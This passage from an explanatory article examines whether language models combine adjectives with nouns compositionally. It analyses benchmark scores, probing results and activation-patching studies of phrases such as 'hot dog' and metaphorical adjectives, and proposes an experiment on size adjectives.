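| "The color of the blue hats is lovely" | 95% | 96% | 72% | 100% |
| "You'll see that the hat is blue in color" | 97% | 100% | 2% | 94% |
| "The blue color of this hat is lovely" | 90% | 86% | 16% | 19% |
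| "The hat is surely a lovely blue color" | 95% | 40% | 19% | 71% |

GPT-2 had the best overall score of the eight models, 71.75%, compared with 94.3% for people. The two scores are not quite comparable, because GPT-2's score matches an average that counts the last two types of sentence three times as heavily as the first two, while the human score is an average that counts all four equally. With equal weights, GPT-2 scores 80.5%.

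The larger GPT-2 scored 2%, while guessing would give 50%, so it must have consistently favored "hat" after the wrong sentence, perhaps because the sentences differed in some other way. The measure also subtracts a term for how likely "This" was to start the second sentence, which could distort the comparison. All eight models date from 2020 or earlier. Their scores come from the words they predicted, whereas a study of internal states has to show that information about the combination is present before the model answers.

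### Erratic answers and successful probes

Dhar and colleagues compared models' answers with their internal states. They tested a base model, a version trained to follow instructions and a larger version from each of four families: Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and have between 2 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder specialise in computer code.

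The models did three tasks. AddOne and PLANE, described earlier, test whether a model can tell what follows from an adjective-noun phrase. The third, CompComb, is a new set of 45 examples, each with a noun and two longer words. In one example, the noun is "coat" and the longer words are "trenchcoat" and "turncoat". A trenchcoat is a coat but a turncoat is a traitor, so the model should choose "trenchcoat" as closer in meaning to "coat". This tests whether a model can recognise when a word's parts do not give its meaning.

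| Model | AddOne (weighted F1) | PLANE (weighted F1) | CompComb (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 77.97 | 36.70 | 66.67 |
| – with instruction training | 18.01 | 33.73 | 72.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | 78.49 | 35.35 | 45.93 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 78.49 | 33.33 | 95.56 |
| – with instruction training | 75.36 | 42.67 | 71.11 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 54.92 | 33.33 | 93.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 77.58 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
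| – with instruction training | 20.87 | 34.57 | 73.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 12.62 | 38.14 | 71.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.49 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
| – with instruction training | 29.61 | 33.33 | 73.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.76 | 36.84 | 45.19 |

The repeated figures in the first two columns are a clue to what the models were doing. F1 combines two measures for each possible answer. Precision is how often the model is right when it gives that answer, and recall is the share of the items with that correct answer that it finds:

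F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The weighted version averages the F1 scores of the two answers, counting each in proportion to how often it is correct. Suppose a model always gives the same answer, and this is correct for a share s of the items. Its precision for that answer is s and its recall is 1, so the F1 is 2s / (1 + s). The F1 for the other answer is 0. The weighted average is therefore:

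weighted F1 = s × 2s / (1 + s) = 2s² / (1 + s)

On a balanced test, s is 0.5 and the formula gives 33.33, which five of the twelve models scored on PLANE. On AddOne, "doesn't follow" is correct about 85% of the time. If it is correct for 330 of the 387 test items, the formula gives 78.49, which three models scored exactly. Each of these models almost certainly gave the same answer to every item.

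On AddOne, no model scored higher than it would have by always giving the more common answer, and CodeLlama 13B and Gemma 2 9B scored close to the 57 or so expected from random guessing. On PLANE, no model reached the 50 expected from random guessing. Scores such as 12.62 mean that a model was usually wrong, perhaps because it kept answering "follows". The scoring may also have missed correct replies, since in one of the two set-ups a reply counted only if it contained the label of the right option.

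Dhar and colleagues conclude that neither size nor instruction training reliably improves performance on these tasks. The scores support this, but the large drops on AddOne probably reflect a change in a model's default answer more than a loss of reasoning ability. Results on PLANE look stable across versions because most versions scored close to what a model would get by always giving the same answer. Such defaults affect CompComb less, and CodeLlama got up to 96% right on it. But CompComb has only 45 examples, and guessing would get 50% right, so it can't reliably distinguish models with similar scores.

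The probes gave more consistent results. For AddOne and PLANE, linear classifiers trained on the internal states predicted the correct answer better than chance in every model and layer tested, usually most accurately in the middle layers. For CompComb, the researchers compared vectors directly instead of training a classifier. They found that the vectors for words like "coat" were closer to "trenchcoat" than to "turncoat" more often than chance. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably form compositional representations but often fail to use them in their answers.

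This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Since AddOne and PLANE hardly require the noun, a probe could beat chance by identifying the adjective, without any information about how it combines with the noun. Goodale and Mascarenhas avoided this problem by comparing a probe that had both words with one that had only the adjective. A similar comparison would show how much of the probes' success depends on the noun.

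Some of the gap between the models' internal states and their answers may arise because the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the models had to answer without that training. The probes could therefore learn a test's conventions, including PLANE's rule that a small mouse is not a small animal. Models have also improved greatly since 2024, so neither the bad answers nor the gap is strong evidence about a model of late 2026.

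### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information the probe finds. A state consists of thousands of numbers, and the probe can pick up any pattern in them that correlates with the correct answer, including one that later layers ignore. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats associations found by probes and the effects of interventions as different grades of evidence.

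Activation patching means replacing a state with one from a different sentence. The two sentences should differ in only one respect, like "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". Repeating the replacement at each word and layer shows where the relevant information is and when the model uses it.

Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) show in *The Geometry of Metaphor* how far the two kinds of evidence can diverge. They studied adjectives whose meaning depends on the noun, as in "warm coffee" and "warm welcome". In Llama 3.1 8B, they identified two directions associated with the difference between literal and metaphorical sentences. One came from logistic regression, a standard method for training a probe, and the other was the average state for metaphorical sentences minus the average for literal ones. They then shifted the model's states along each direction and measured how much its answers changed.

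| Change to the answer | Direction from the probe | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|
| from "metaphoric" to "literal" | 0.038 | 0.227 |
| from "literal" to "metaphoric" | 0.051 | 0.471 |

The scale is standardised, and higher numbers mean a stronger effect. The probe's direction had hardly any effect on the model's output, although the researchers had trained the probe on the same states. If they had tested only that direction, they might have concluded that the model didn't use the information at all.

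### Hot dogs and warm welcomes

Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, used patching to find where Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, forms the meaning of "hot dog". The model normally continued "The hot dog was" with "too spicy for the child" and "The cold dog was" with "shivering in the snow". Tuomi replaced one of the model's internal states at a time in the first sentence with the matching state from the second.

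| Word whose state was replaced | Layer | Probability of a food word next | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.16 | "too spicy for the child" |
| hot | 2 | 0.13 | "too hot to eat, so" |
| dog | 2 | 0.00 | "panting heavily, so the" |
| dog | 20 | 0.13 | "too spicy for the little girl" |
| was | 2 | 0.16 | "more expensive than the hamburger" |
| was | 20 | 0.00 | "shivering in the cold weather" |

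By layer 2, replacing the state at "hot" made little difference, because the model had already copied the information to "dog". The state at "dog" was essential in the early layers but not in the later ones, and the reverse was true of "was". So the model combined the words at the noun and then passed the result to "was", where it predicts the next word. One would expect this order in a model that reads from left to right.

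Tuomi also moved the state for "cold dog" towards "hot dog" in three separate respects, making what it represented more edible, less like a pet, or hotter. At layer 20, making it more edible accounted for 3% of the switch from animal words to food words, and making it less like a pet accounted for 1%. Doing both accounted for 98%. Making it hotter had no effect, so the combined meaning was not simply "dog" plus heat. This makes sense because the food is still called a hot dog when it is cold.

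However, "hot dog" is a fixed expression, so a model could retrieve its meaning from memory once the two words come together, as the recall view predicts. The result shows that the model uses a state that depends on both words, but not that it can work out the meaning of a new phrase. The result also comes from one small model and a single pair of sentences, chosen as one of the clearest cases from several hundred. In two other models, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe classified the "dog" of "hot dog" as food with near certainty, but Tuomi did no patching on those models.

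Li and colleagues studied more varied phrases, and the adjective keeps a recognisable meaning in each. Besides single directions, they searched for a group of 16 or 32 directions, out of the thousands in a state, that would switch a model's answer between "literal" and "metaphoric". Replacing only the part of the state along those directions switched 64–84% of the answers across seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

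Such a switch could change the model's choice of label without affecting how it interprets the adjective, so Li and colleagues also had the models write explanations of the adjective. For an icy pavement, Llama 3.1 8B normally explained "icy" as "extremely cold and slippery", but after the intervention it wrote "extremely cold and unfriendly". The same part of the state can thus affect whether the model gives an adjective its physical or its social meaning. But the intervention changed explanations much less often than labels, in 9–47% of cases depending on the model and the direction of the change, and it had to be five times as strong. An intervention that strong may produce states that never occur in normal use.

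The two studies differ on how general the effect is. Li and colleagues found that one set of directions for all their adjectives usually worked better than separate sets for categories such as temperature and taste, and they infer a general concept of metaphor. Tuomi found that Phi-2 linked each metaphor to its own subject, such as "cold" to moods and "bright" to intelligence, with no common marker of figurative language. The results may differ partly because Li and colleagues trained their directions on a task with the same two labels for every adjective. If Tuomi is right, the model handles metaphors more like "tall", where the noun determines how the adjective applies.

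### Interventions on which word goes with which

Other recent interventions test how models track which attribute belongs to which thing, as they must in "a tall man beside a low building". *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) found a small part of the state that works like a grid, with a cell for each combination of an entity and a relation. When the researchers moved an attribute such as "Berlin" from one cell to another, the model gave it as the answer to a different question. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tested whether states pair words with roles, as McCoy and colleagues propose. It built replacement states from such pairs, and in OLMo-2-13B these changed the output almost exactly as real states did. Both results support the composition view because they suggest that models reuse a word in different roles, which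 is one of the things Pavlick requires.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) found no sign that models assign words to roles using the small part of the state whose contents they can readily put into words. Pushing the state along directions in this part did affect two of the three models' answers about roles. The models may keep the pairing of words with roles elsewhere in the state, so this result doesn't contradict the other two studies. It is another case where a model's output contains information that the model doesn't rely on.

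None of these experiments changes a model's estimate of an object's size and then checks how that affects its interpretation of "tall". Models' internal states do seem to contain the necessary size information. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B descriptions of things and used its internal states to predict how people rate those things on features such as an animal's size or speed. The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and feature. Xu and colleagues warn that the model may not use these representations when it writes ordinary text.

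Researchers could test this for size by changing the model's internal state at "teapot". They would find the direction in that state that corresponds to typical height, push the state towards larger things, and ask the model whether a 30 cm teapot is tall. If the model combines "tall" with the noun's usual size, its answer should change from yes to no, and its answer for "short" should change from no to yes. Its answer about whether the teapot is red should stay the same. We would not expect this pattern from a model that relies on remembered phrases. The same experiment could also help test the missing-sizes view. If a model wrongly calls an 18 cm teapot short, and correcting the typical height in its internal state corrects the answer, the fault was in its knowledge of teapots.
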